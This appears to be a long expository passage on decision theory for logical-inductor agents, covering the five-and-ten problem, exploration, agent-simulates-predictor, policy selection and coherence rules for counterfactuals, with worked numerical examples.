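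The prices can satisfy the criterion because the criterion constrains probabilities, and a conditional probability is a ratio of two of them. As the agent keeps taking the 5, the price of "A_n = 10" must fall towards zero. Suppose it has reached 0.001. The conditional expectation is 1 if all of that probability goes to cases in which the 10 brings 1, and 0 if it all goes to cases in which the 10 brings nothing. These two sets of prices differ by only 0.001 on "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1", and the difference shrinks as the 10 becomes less likely. The implication "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" is provable, so its price has to approach 1, but this doesn't settle the conditional expectation. The implication's price is already 0.999 when the conditional expectation is 0, because the implication is true whenever the agent takes the 5.

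If the traders were ordered differently, the wealthiest one might instead keep the value of the 10 near 1. The agent would then take the 10, the market would settle the bet, and the trader would be right. Both markets meet the criterion, but the value of the 10 is about 0 in the first and about 1 in the second, so the two agents choose differently.

Two inductors can disagree in this way even about a single agent. Suppose a second inductor, with its traders in a different order, uses the same deductive process to bet on the first agent, which always takes the 5. The second inductor can estimate the value of the 10 at close to 1 on every round, and no observation will count against that estimate, just as none counts against the first inductor's. Here the order of the traders is the part of the reference predictor that determines what the 10 would have brought.

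If a trader makes a bad action look good, the agent takes it and the trader loses money. A mistake that makes a good action look bad lasts longer, because the agent avoids the action and nobody finds out. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish this from the proof-based version, where the agent's choice makes the spurious claim true. Here, the choice only removes the feedback that would have corrected the claim.

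### Would proofs help?

Slepnev, whose halting-oracle agent used the chicken rule, replied under Garrabrant's post that agents with a halting oracle don't need the rule. Slepnev thought this suggested that the problem came from the approximation, not from the ideal agent that the inductor approximates.

The reply cites Slepnev's older post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, in which an agent finds every provable sentence that links one of its actions to an outcome, then takes the action linked to the best outcome. As with the search that tries the highest payoff first, the agent may still find spurious proofs about a rejected action, but they do no harm because it still gets the best outcome it found.

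The method works because the agent can pick the best of several conflicting conditionals and then make it come true. An agent that uses conditional probabilities has only one number for each action, so it has no such choice. Another comment under *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* points out that the chicken rule is still useful for EDT because it keeps the conditional probabilities well defined.

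Eisenstat agreed with Slepnev that provability can solve this instance. Suppose an inductor's prices obey the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every round, and that it gives each sentence probability 1 as soon as the sentence is proved. The definition of U_n yields a short proof that if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1. "A_n = 10 and U_n = 0" then has probability exactly 0, so all the probability of "A_n = 10", however small, is on cases where U_n = 1. The expectation of U_n conditional on A_n = 10 is therefore 1, and traders can't change it, however much money they have.

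But this repair works only if the implication is proved before the agent chooses. Eisenstat explained that the example was an illustration, and that the intended use is in problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience. Suppose the value of the 10 on round n depends on a computation of 2^n steps, which is more than a quintillion steps by round 60. The inductor may have learned from earlier results that these computations nearly always make the 10 the better choice. A trader can still bet that the rounds on which the agent takes the 10 are the exceptions, and if the agent never takes it, the market cancels that bet every time. Eisenstat thought this was a different kind of problem from the provability one and expected it to need new ideas.

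The example proves that the criterion alone cannot guarantee the 10, but it doesn't show how often an inductor with an ordinary list of traders would go wrong. A trader with most of the money may be a far-fetched opponent, and another commenter asked whether it represents the basic difficulty. Eisenstat replied that researchers often assume the worst case because the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

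### Making the agent try the other action

The same commenter suggested giving money to traders that bet on every action, so that the market never puts any action's probability below some ε. Eisenstat answered that the dominant trader still wouldn't lose any money, because its bets are canceled unless the agent takes the 10. For the trader to lose money, the agent has to actually take the 10 sometimes, and a market probability of at least ε doesn't guarantee that.

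*Exploration* means occasionally taking an action that does not look best, in order to learn what it brings. Garrabrant builds it into the agent by adding two instructions before the comparison:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, output 5.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, output 10.
3. Otherwise, output 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), and output 10 if not.

The agent explores when the market gives an action too low a probability, rather than by tossing a coin. The chicken rule similarly makes an agent take an action that PA rules out. *What would I do* gives a simpler example, a program that outputs "left" if the inductor gives "left" a probability below one half, and "right" otherwise. The price of "left" has to stay close to one half. If it settled at 0.4, the program would always output "left" and traders could profit by buying, and if it settled at 0.6, they could profit by selling.

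In the five-and-ten problem, the price of "A_n = 10" has to stay close to ε while the 5 looks better. If it stayed below ε, the agent would take the 10 every time and buyers would profit. If it stayed above ε, the agent would never take the 10, and anyone who bought at that price would lose at least ε per share on every round. The agent therefore takes the 10 on roughly a fraction ε of rounds. Each time it does, the dominant trader's contracts about the 10 settle and the trader loses almost $1 per contract, until it runs out of money. The conditional expectations for the 5 and the 10 then approach 0.5 and 1, and the agent takes the 10 except when it explores the 5.

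According to Garrabrant, the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction ε of rounds. More exactly, the *lower density* of the rounds with a 5 is at most ε, which means that the share of rounds so far on which the agent has taken the 5 keeps returning to about ε or less, however long the agent runs. This holds whatever the order of traders, but the order affects how long the agent takes to converge. If ε is 0.01 and the dominant trader has enough money to cover a hundred settled losses, it can keep the agent on the 5 for about 10,000 rounds.

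A similar difference between expecting an action and taking it appears in proof-based agents. Suppose an agent takes the action that looks better with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, and searches for proofs about the expected payoff of such mixtures. A spurious proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0 would imply that mostly taking the $5 yields 5(1 − ε) + 0ε = 5 − 5ε dollars on average. It actually yields 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε. Finding the proof would make its conclusion false, so the agent can no longer derive it through Löb's theorem. This works only because the agent sometimes takes the $10.

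### How much exploration is enough?

An agent that explores at a constant rate ε never gets closer than ε to always choosing well. *Density zero exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, examines whether the rate can shrink to zero without letting the dominant trader survive.

If the agent explores with probability 2^−n on round n, the probabilities add up to 1, so it can be expected to explore only about once in the whole infinite run, and a rich enough trader can afford that. With probability 1/n, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a trader that attacks the good action on every round loses everything. But a trader can also attack only on rounds 2, 4, 8, …, which may be the rounds that matter most. The chances of exploration on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which again add up to 1.

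Price-triggered exploration lets traders exploit the low rate in another way. A second wealthy trader can hold the price of the good action just above the threshold in a sparse set of rounds, so that the exploration instruction never fires in those rounds. When the threshold is constant, this costs at least ε per share each time and ruins the trader, but when the threshold is 1/n and the rounds are far enough apart, the total cost is finite.

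The solution is to make the agent explore infinitely often on every set of rounds that a trader could single out. Only efficient programs trade, so it is enough to consider sets that an efficient program can recognise. Give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On round n, let X_n be 1/k if n is the kth member of X, and 0 if n is not in X. The agent explores with probability

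Σ p(X) · X_n,

where the sum runs over all the sets. Along any one set X, the probabilities add up to at least p(X) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite. Yet the probability on round n tends to 0 as n grows, so the cost of exploring becomes negligible if actions have only short-term effects.

The guarantee also depends on timely feedback. The argument that the agent explores infinitely often is that otherwise a trader could profit forever by selling shares in the claim that it will explore. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* observes that if the results reach the market very late, this trader may go ever deeper into possible debt while it waits. If it limits its bets to stay solvent, it trades too rarely to make unlimited money when the chance of exploring shrinks like 1/k. A later update resolves this, assuming that the set of rounds in question contains an easily computed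 sequence whose results arrive on a predictable schedule.

Exploring less often doesn't help with an action the agent must never take. If one action destroys all value forever, the agent has to avoid it every time, but the argument against malicious traders only works if the agent takes every action infinitely often. *Density zero exploration* acknowledges that these requirements contradict each other. Even an agent that explores with an independent 1% chance on each of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of trying the untested action at least once. The agent could explore only when the information is worth the risk, but it would have to judge the risk before trying the action, using the estimates that exploration was supposed to correct.

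### The results of exploring and the results of choosing

With enough exploration and timely feedback, all logical inductors eventually converge on the same estimate of the 10's average payoff in the rounds where the agent explored it, whatever the order of their traders. But the agent needs to estimate what it would get if it chose the 10.

The number it consults mixes the two:

E(U | A = 10) = P(explored | A = 10) · E(U | explored the 10) + P(chosen | A = 10) · E(U | chose the 10).

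While the agent prefers the 5, almost every 10 it takes is an exploration. The first weight is therefore close to 1, and the agent predicts the results of choosing from an expectation that describes the results of exploring. This is safe in Garrabrant's example because the utility depends only on the number the agent outputs. In other problems, the utility may depend on how the agent arrived at its output. Garrabrant notes that exploring and choosing may take different amounts of computing time and, more importantly, that one may make the action easier for others to predict.

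A difference in computing time is enough for a counterexample. Suppose taking the 10 gives a reward of 1 if the agent spends at least a second deciding, and 0 otherwise. Exploring takes a tenth of a second, because the agent skips the comparison, while choosing takes two seconds. The inductor correctly learns that exploring the 10 always gives 0, so the agent keeps taking the 5 for 0.5, though it would get 1 if it chose the 10. This can happen without a malicious trader, and more exploration only makes the agent more confident that the 10 gives 0. If the rule were reversed, so that only a quick decision to take the 10 was rewarded, exploration would make the 10 look good, and the agent would discover the mistake as soon as it chose the 10.

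### Does the order of traders express a preference?

A 2026 proposal interprets Garrabrant's example differently. Every order of the list produces an inductor that meets the same standard of rationality, so the proposal treats the order as an inductive bias, an arbitrary rule about which hypotheses get attention first. It suggests that such biases give an agent its character and preferences. On this reading, the agent that always takes the 5 strongly prefers the 5, so it isn't failing at anything, and a utility function that ranks the 10 higher is the wrong description of it. Anyone who wants an agent that takes the 10 can change the order.

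This works for predicting behaviour from outside, since an observer who assumes the agent prefers the 5 will predict every one of its choices. It also gives a purpose to the freedom in the definition, because two reasoners can predict equally well and still behave differently.

The agent's choice of the 5 looks much more like the result of a mistaken belief than of a preference for the 5. Its program compares expectations of U, which is higher for the 10, and the dominant trader's bets are about how much U the 10 would bring. An agent that simply liked the 5 would take it while expecting the 10 to yield 1, whereas this agent expects the 10 to yield almost nothing. Exploration can tell the two apart. Once the agent has taken the 10 often enough, the dominant trader goes broke and the agent switches to the 10, although its utility function hasn't changed. A preference for the 5 would have no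 reason to disappear when the agent learned how much U the 10 brings.

A related worry is that the proposal counts only *revealed* preferences, those that an agent's choices display. The proposal's reply is that if preferences are a concept for predicting actions, revealed preferences are the only kind, and that if taking the 5 went against something in the inductor, this would appear as prediction error, and a wealthy trader would push towards the 10 and might eventually win. In Garrabrant's example there is no such error, because the market correctly predicts that the agent will take the 5 and receive 0.5. A trader that bets on the agent taking the 10 loses money, and one that bets on what the agent would receive for taking the 10 never gets paid.

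The advice to change the order has a similar weakness, since choosing the right order requires already knowing that the 10 is better. An agent in an unfamiliar problem was relying on the inductor to find that out. Calling the order a preference may be reasonable when describing an agent whose behaviour is already known, but two inductors with different orders still assign values of 0 and 1 to the same untaken action, so the dependence remains.

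## How does the strength of the predictor change what the agent's choice affects?

In the five-and-ten problem, the only predictor that matters is the one that supplies the agent's own conditionals. Newcomb's problem adds a second predictor, which decides what goes into the opaque box. The agent will treat its choice as affecting what is in that box only if its conditionals connect the choice with the prediction. Whether they do depends largely on how much the second predictor can work out compared with the agent.

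### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it bases its prediction on the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and has time to run the predictor's whole program before choosing.

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full. The answer now has probability 1, and it keeps probability 1 whichever action the agent conditions on.
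2. If the box is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. If the box is empty, the amounts are $1,000 and nothing. The agent takes both boxes in either case.
3. The predictor can follow the first two steps without running the agent. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, and its extra computing power seems to have cost it $1 million. This problem is usually called *agent simulates predictor* (ASP). The agent hasn't computed its own choice, so both actions are still possible from its point of view. But it has computed the prediction, so the prediction looks fixed.

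*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version based on a model of Slepnev's. It uses two proof systems, PA and ZFC. ZFC is the standard axiom system for set theory and can prove that whatever PA proves is true. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to some length N for one that shows what the agent will do. The agent searches PA proofs without that limit. It looks first for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, and takes the first action it finds.

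The agent has time to check the predictor's entire search, so PA proves what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent soon finds that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the best payoff the agent can find is $1,000, for taking both. ZFC quickly proves that the agent takes both in either case, so the predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap proof systems and time limits, so that the agent searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the predictor searches PA proofs for as long as it needs. The agent can't finish the predictor's reasoning before choosing, but ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that the agent does, so taking one box pays $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of anything better and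 takes one box. The predictor can trace the agent's whole search in PA, so it fills the box.

A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes may be correct in the unfavourable case. PA doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as the agent can prove, the predictor may be making mistakes. The commenter still worries that the agent's system proves that taking one box pays nothing but doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000, because one would expect it to prove both (the second spuriously) or neither.

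The same weakness appears in games. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game that Soares and Fallenstein took from Slepnev. A human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1, because any other number would get it nothing.

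A stronger reasoner could always leave some of its computing power unused, so it is strange that it should do worse. The human who writes 9 is like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees this and has to swerve. An agent that simulates its opponent before choosing puts itself in the second driver's position. But deciding first can't settle every game, since both players may want to do it.

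### Reasoning that a weaker predictor can follow

The agent's choice can affect a weak predictor's guess only if the agent can argue that "if I take one box, the predictor will expect me to take one box," and the predictor can reach that expectation with the time and axioms it has. The agent therefore has to reason in a way that the predictor can follow. If the agent's decision rests on a year of computing, a predictor that has only an hour has little basis for predicting it unless some shortcut reveals the outcome.

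A variant, the *limited predictor problem*, shows how strict this requirement can be. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes the agent will take both boxes if the simulation hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle does well if N is moderately large, because the oracle does the hard computation instantly. The agent's own program then finishes after a few steps, and the agent can prove that the predictor's simulation will reach the result.

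Without an oracle, success depends on how easy N is to describe. Suppose N is a huge random number with no shorter description than its digits. The predictor's program has to contain N, so it is about log N bits long. Any proof about the predictor has to include that program, so it is at least as long. Searching all proofs of that length takes exponentially many steps in the length, which is more than N, so the predictor runs out of time before the agent decides. If N is a number like a googolplex, which can be defined in a few symbols, the proof can be short. An agent that keeps track of its own running time can then find the proof, take one box and finish well within the limit.

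The discussion under *Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post, explains why it is hard to find a general rule that tells proof-based agents when to stop thinking. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) and the agent searches in PA. An agent that always stopped early could reason that if it takes one box, there is a short proof of this for the predictor to find. But the agent should stop early only in problems like this one, and think longer where that helps. It has to decide to stop while the predictor can still prove what it does, but after checking that the predictor won't reach any false conclusions. There is probably no such moment, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor is more likely to have one, since it can learn from experience to trust a stronger system's results without proving that the system is sound.

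Researchers also disagree about whether ASP is a fair test. If the game repeats and a slow predictor learns only from the agent's past choices, a patient learning agent comes to take one box, because it can work out that doing so for long enough will get the box filled. This needs no unusual counterfactuals, since earlier choices cause later predictions. An agent that cares little about the future will still take both boxes. If the predictor instead reads only the agent's program and ignores its past choices, the same patient learner ends up taking both boxes, which some researchers don't regard as a failure.

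### A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent

Garrabrant examined the case in which neither side is stronger, by making the agent's own inductor the predictor. The agent again outputs 5 or 10 on round n, but its utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000.

The first term slightly favours the 10, and the second gives a much larger reward when the market expects the 5. If the market is certain of one action, the utilities are as follows.

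| | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Market certain of the 5 | 0.105 | 0.110 |
| Market certain of the 10 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets 0.105, because the market learns to predict that choice, while one that reliably takes the 10 gets 0.010. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent does better if the market predicts the 5, but whatever the market predicts, the agent gets 0.005 more by taking the 10 than by taking the 5.

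Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to assign probabilities even to claims about its own probabilities, so the agent can find out the probability p of "A_n = 5" before it acts. Conditional on taking the 5, the agent expects (5 + 100p)/1000, and conditional on taking the 10, it expects (10 + 100p)/1000. Because p is the same in both cases, the agent always expects 0.005 more from the 10.

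Exploration doesn't correct this. Suppose the agent usually takes the 5 and explores the 10 on 1% of rounds. The market can't predict which rounds those will be, so it keeps p near 0.99. The agent gets about 0.104 on ordinary rounds and about 0.109 when it explores, so it learns that the 10 is better and switches. The market then adjusts, and p falls to about 0.01. The agent now gets 0.011 for the 10 and 0.006 when it explores the 5, so it concludes that switching was right. It has lost almost nine tenths of its utility, even though all its estimates of what exploring brings are accurate.

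The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose both start by cooperating, so each gets 2. When the agent explores defection, the opponent fails to predict it and cooperates, and the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves both with 1. By then, exploring cooperation gets the agent 0, so it never gets a reason to return to cooperating.

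### A predictor that foresees exploration

The agent would learn the opposite lesson if we replaced P_n in the utility function with Q_n, a predictor strong enough to predict when the agent will explore. When the agent explores the 10, Q_n predicts the 10, and the agent gets 0.010 instead of 0.110. When it explores the 5, Q_n predicts the 5, and the agent gets 0.105. The 5 now looks far better, so the agent settles on it.

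The agent's rule and its payments for each pair of prediction and action have not changed. In the equal case, the agent learned from exploration what happens when it takes an action the predictor did not expect. With the stronger predictor, it learns what happens when the predictor expected the action. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know the latter, since a good predictor will usually expect its deliberate choices.

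*Predictable Exploration* considers getting the same result against weaker predictors by making the exploration easy to foresee. The obvious way, using a very simple pseudorandom rule, also lets the agent's own inductor foresee the exploration. The other actions then again get a probability close to zero, so their conditional expectations may be undefined or arbitrary. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent would also learn that others take advantage of it when it cooperates predictably.

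To get around the first difficulty, the post has the agent decide from an earlier state of its market. This earlier market can't predict the exploration, so its conditionals remain well defined. Other reasoners that have run for longer can predict the exploration and respond to it.

### Conditionals from an earlier stage

In 2018 Nisan Stiennon turned this idea into a definition of counterfactuals. Let P_n be the inductor's prices when the agent acts, and P_k its prices at an earlier stage k. The probability of an outcome φ, on the supposition of an action ψ, is

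Σ P_k(φ | ψ and Y = y) · P_n(Y = y),

where the sum runs over the values y of a variable Y. According to P_k, Y must be independent of ψ. The earlier stage supplies the judgement of what would follow from the action, and the later stage is used only to update on Y.

In Stiennon's version of ASP, the predictor is one stage behind the agent. It puts $1,000,000 · P_{n−1}(one box) in the opaque box, and the agent gets another $1,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent normally takes one box and explores in the ordinary way, it finds that taking both pays about $1,001,000, because the predictor didn't predict it, so the agent starts taking both. Stiennon's agent instead decides at stage k whether to explore, early enough that the predictor can compute the result by stage n − 1. Taking both boxes when exploring then pays only $1,000, while taking one pays $1,000,000, so the agent takes one box.

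The variable Y is needed because the early stage also lacks other information. Suppose taking both boxes brings an extra $1,000,000 if a sentence X is true. The predictor and the early stage both give X a probability of one half, but the agent knows whether X is true by the time it acts. The best policy is to take both boxes if X is true and one if it is false. Since the predictor can't tell which the agent will do, it puts $500,000 in the opaque box. The agent gets $1,501,000 when X is true and $500,000 when it is false, an average of $1,000,500. That is $500 more than it would get by always taking one box.

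Conditionals from stage k alone don't support this policy. When X is false, the agent correctly expects $500,000 for taking one box. The stage k estimate for taking both is $501,000, based on an empty box, the sure $1,000 and a half chance of the bonus. The agent would therefore take both, although it knows there will be no bonus. If Y records whether X is true, the estimate for taking both falls to $1,000 and the agent takes one box. When X is true, taking both is worth $1,501,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. With this Y, the policy is consistent with the estimates it relies on.

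The results depend on k and Y, which here make up the reference predictor. If k is too late, the early stage has already worked out the prediction or the agent's choice, and if k is too early, the early stage's conditionals are poor. Y has to include everything the agent should take into account but nothing that would reveal its action. For example, if Y included the contents of the opaque box, taking both boxes would look $1,000 better whatever the opaque box held, as it does to the agent in ASP.

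Useful information often isn't independent of the action. Stiennon therefore tried to construct Y from a larger variable X (now a record of many informative sentences), keeping as much information as possible without revealing anything about the action. This resembles the problem of publishing useful data without exposing individuals, which is studied in *differential privacy*. Stiennon measured how much information Y gives about X once the action is known. He also stated a theorem that some agents built this way do at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action.

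Stiennon later added a warning that the article had major flaws. The theorem and the examples work only if Y carries as much information as possible about X by itself, without knowledge of the action. For example, suppose X and the action are independent coin tosses, and Y records whether they match. Someone who knows the action can work out X from Y, but anyone else learns nothing about X from Y. The original measure would still give this Y the same score as a direct report of X.

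The other flaw is that the result depends heavily on the choice of X. The assumption in the post was that X only needed to contain enough information, but Stiennon concluded that this isn't sufficient. The agent also has to receive a suitable k from outside. Even the original theorem established only that a suitable logical inductor exists, and the proof obtained one by adding a wealthy trader that always bets on the best constant action. The order of traders would therefore have mattered as well. Stiennon later made another proposal, which uses reflective oracles.

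### A bit that the predictor does not know

A stronger predictor that foresees exploration can still leave the agent with a problem if the agent knows something that the predictor doesn't. In Garrabrant's second obstacle, this is a random bit b_n, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent learns the bit before it acts. The predictor Q_n is far more powerful than the agent, but it receives the bits much later. It does know exactly what the agent would do if given either value. The utility is

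U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

If the bit is 1, the agent gets the large reward when the predictor predicts that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. If the bit is 0, there is no large reward. The agent has four possible policies.

| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
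| Always take the 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 5 if the bit is 0, 10 if it is 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 10 if the bit is 0, 5 if it is 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy is to take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1. But the agent learns the bit first. If it sees a 1, it can't change what it would have done on seeing a 0, so it takes the 10. If it sees a 0, the prediction no longer affects its utility, so it also takes the 10 then. It averages 0.010, less than a fifth of what it could get. The predictor's conditionals are accurate here, so improving them wouldn't help.

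Garrabrant considers this an artificial version of an ordinary situation. People who want to be able to keep secrets sometimes refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do. This leaves them worse off when they have no secret. Poker players likewise have to consider their strong hands when playing weak ones. An agent that hasn't yet seen the bit, and knows that it will take the 10 in either case, would want to commit itself to the 5, or better still to the best policy, so it would prefer to replace its own decision theory.

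A simpler numerical example shows why the agent has to choose both responses together. An agent will see a value of 0 or 1 and then take action 0 or 1. A predictor estimates the probability that it takes action 1 after seeing a 0, called p, and after seeing a 1, called q. The agent's utility is p − 100(p − q)². If it always takes action 0, it gets 0. From there, changing only its response to a 0 gives −99, changing only its response to a 1 gives −100, and changing both gives 1. An agent that considers each response separately, holding the other fixed, can stay stuck at 0.

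UDT solves such problems for a Bayesian agent. The agent starts with a prior, a single set of probabilities over everything it might observe. Before acting, it returns to that prior, in which the bit is still undecided, and chooses the policy with the best average. In Garrabrant's problem, this gives 0.0575.

A logical inductor has no obvious prior of this kind. A Bayesian agent's present beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed, so undoing an observation is well defined. An inductor's prices change both because it has observed more and because it has computed for longer, so its prices on day n are not its prices on day 1 conditioned on the events in between. Its early prices may violate the laws of probability and fail to reflect simple connections that it finds later. Garrabrant reports that an earlier construction, the universal inductor, was meant to provide a prior but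 does not work for this purpose.

The difficulty is greatest when the bit is a mathematical fact. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* uses the parity of the nth digit of pi as an example. An agent that has computed the digit would have to go back to a state in which both answers seemed possible but it already knew the other mathematics needed for a sensible choice. An inductor's early state is a finite table of prices, which may have no entry for the digit. The post considers replacing the table with an algorithm that can answer questions from the inductor's future self. The future self might ask about the digit at position 145,253,846 and allow the algorithm a number of steps proportional to that position.

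### Choosing a policy before learning too much

An early stage of the inductor can still substitute for a prior. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017), the agent runs its inductor to an early stage f(n), possibly as early as log n, and then chooses a policy, which is a program that takes the later prices P_n and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action the policy returns. It also explores policies occasionally, using a rule that the early market can't predict.

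The market at an early stage f(n) may not even have traded in sentences that mention n, because those sentences are too long when n is very large. Demski therefore makes the early stage evaluate policies for an unspecified round x with f(x) = f(n). The policy can use the actual n later.

This method handles ASP if the agent chooses its policy at a stage f(n) that is sufficiently early compared with the predictor's stage g(n), even though the agent goes on to reason to a later stage n. The predictor can then simulate the choice of policy and respond to it. It fills the box for policies that predictably take one box, so the agent learns to choose them. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident, the agent may settle on a policy that takes one box just over 95% of the time.

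The method also handles *counterfactual mugging*, a problem much like the one with the hidden bit. A predictor tosses a coin. If it comes up heads, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it comes up tails, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin is a mathematical fact that stage f(n) cannot compute, the early market gives both results some weight, so the agent pays when asked. If stage f(n) can compute it, the agent refuses. A slower-growing f makes the agent pay even when the coin is easier to compute, but the agent then takes longer to reach reasonable policies.

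The choice of stage can even affect whether the agent exists. Suppose a creator runs the agent only if its program shows that it would plant flowers. The agent slightly prefers not to plant them, but it would rather exist and plant them than not exist. If it already knows that it exists when it chooses its policy, it has no reason to plant them. To have a reason, it must choose from a stage where it is still uncertain whether it exists, which may be impossible if the deductive process contains facts about the agent from the start.

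In the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing policies instead of actions avoids teaching the agent that predictable cooperation invites defection. One possible policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it assigns to the opponent cooperating. An opponent that understands this has a reason to cooperate. But *Predictable Exploration* notes that ordinary EDT and CDT agents would still defect against NicerBot. A shrewder opponent might defect selectively to teach the agent a more generous policy. It is also unclear what happens when two agents choose their policies at different stages.

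Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines f. The early stage has to know enough to recognise a sensible policy, but not enough to know the prediction or the coin's outcome. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), could decide how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto replies that adding stages protects better against learning too much, but also gives the earliest stage's poor judgement more influence. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information, and so learned it, or was lucky enough to start with the right prior.

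Demski would rather look for a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore, because mistakes in either direction can be serious. An agent that ignores too much may give power over its choices to beings we don't think exist, and one that learns too much may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

The edited version of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* connects this with counterfactuals in general. An embedded agent can't see its problem as the designer does, as a function from agents to outcomes, but it can recover something similar by going back to a stage when its choice was still uncertain. Each stage gives a different function. In ASP, the contents of the box vary with the agent's policy at an early stage but are fixed at a late one. Demski finds nothing that makes one of these functions the correct one, though some stages have most of the properties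 people want from a counterfactual.

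## Can rules of coherence narrow the range of acceptable counterfactuals?

Two people can follow all the rules of probability theory and still disagree about how likely it is to rain tomorrow. The rules constrain how each person's probabilities fit together, for example by requiring the probabilities of rain and of no rain to add up to 1. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski describes a theory that treats counterfactuals in the same way, and credits it to Eisenstat. According to this *subjective theory*, decision theorists have looked too hard for the one correct procedure for working out what would happen if an agent took a different action. On this view, they should start by assuming that a wide range of answers is acceptable, and then look for the rules of coherence that every rational set of answers obeys.

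If the theory is right, two reference predictors can disagree about what would have happened had the agent taken the $10, without either being at fault. How much they can disagree depends on the rules of coherence they must follow.

### A minimal rule

Write C(A | B) for "if B were so, A would be so." The basic rule is

C(A | B) and B → A.

One rule of coherence is that if a counterfactual's condition comes true, its consequence must come true as well. Someone who believes that taking the $10 would bring nothing has to give up that belief after taking the money and receiving $10. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual about any action it is willing to take by taking that action. The rule doesn't restrict counterfactuals about actions the agent never takes, which are the ones that Garrabrant's dominant trader bet on.

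Demski's *permissive CDT* adds little to this rule. "CDT" here covers any theory that relies on a separate judgement of what an action would bring about, even if that judgement doesn't involve physical causes. The agent takes the action with the highest counterfactual value, without a chicken rule or forced exploration. Further axioms can be added as long as they leave two-boxing in Newcomb's problem acceptable. But adding too many axioms from ordinary logic would bring back an old problem. If everything the agent can prove also held in its counterfactuals, an agent that had proved it would take the $5 could not make sense of taking the $10.

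Forced exploration would sooner or later include a disastrous action, so permissive CDT experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. A proof that such an agent learns the consequences of its actions probably has to assume that the environment has no traps (actions that do irreversible damage) and that the agent gets enough feedback about its utility. Demski expects permissive CDT to also need the assumption that the agent doesn't face problems like Newcomb's.

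### Why experience may not settle Newcomb's problem

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and prizes of $1 in the small box and $10 in the big one. The agent's beliefs come from a logical inductor whose traders can also bet on counterfactuals. Let p be the market's probability that the agent takes one box this round.

Under the *physical hypothesis*, the contents of the big box are fixed. Since the predictor is perfect, the box is full with probability p, so one-boxing would bring 10p and two-boxing would bring 1 + 10p. Under the *logical hypothesis*, the prediction varies with the choice, so one-boxing would bring 10 and two-boxing would bring 1.

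If the market assigns probability 1 to two-boxing, p is 0 and both hypotheses predict a payoff of 1 for two-boxing. If it assigns probability 1 to one-boxing, both predict a payoff of 10 for one-boxing. In both cases, the hypotheses disagree only about the action the agent doesn't take, so the round gives the market no evidence about which is right. An agent that believes the physical hypothesis two-boxes on such rounds.

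The hypotheses differ more when the market can't predict what the agent will do, perhaps because the value of experimenting makes the two actions look about equally good. With p at one half, the physical hypothesis gives 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing. Whichever action the agent takes, the payoff will match the logical hypothesis's prediction, so traders who bet on that hypothesis should get rich.

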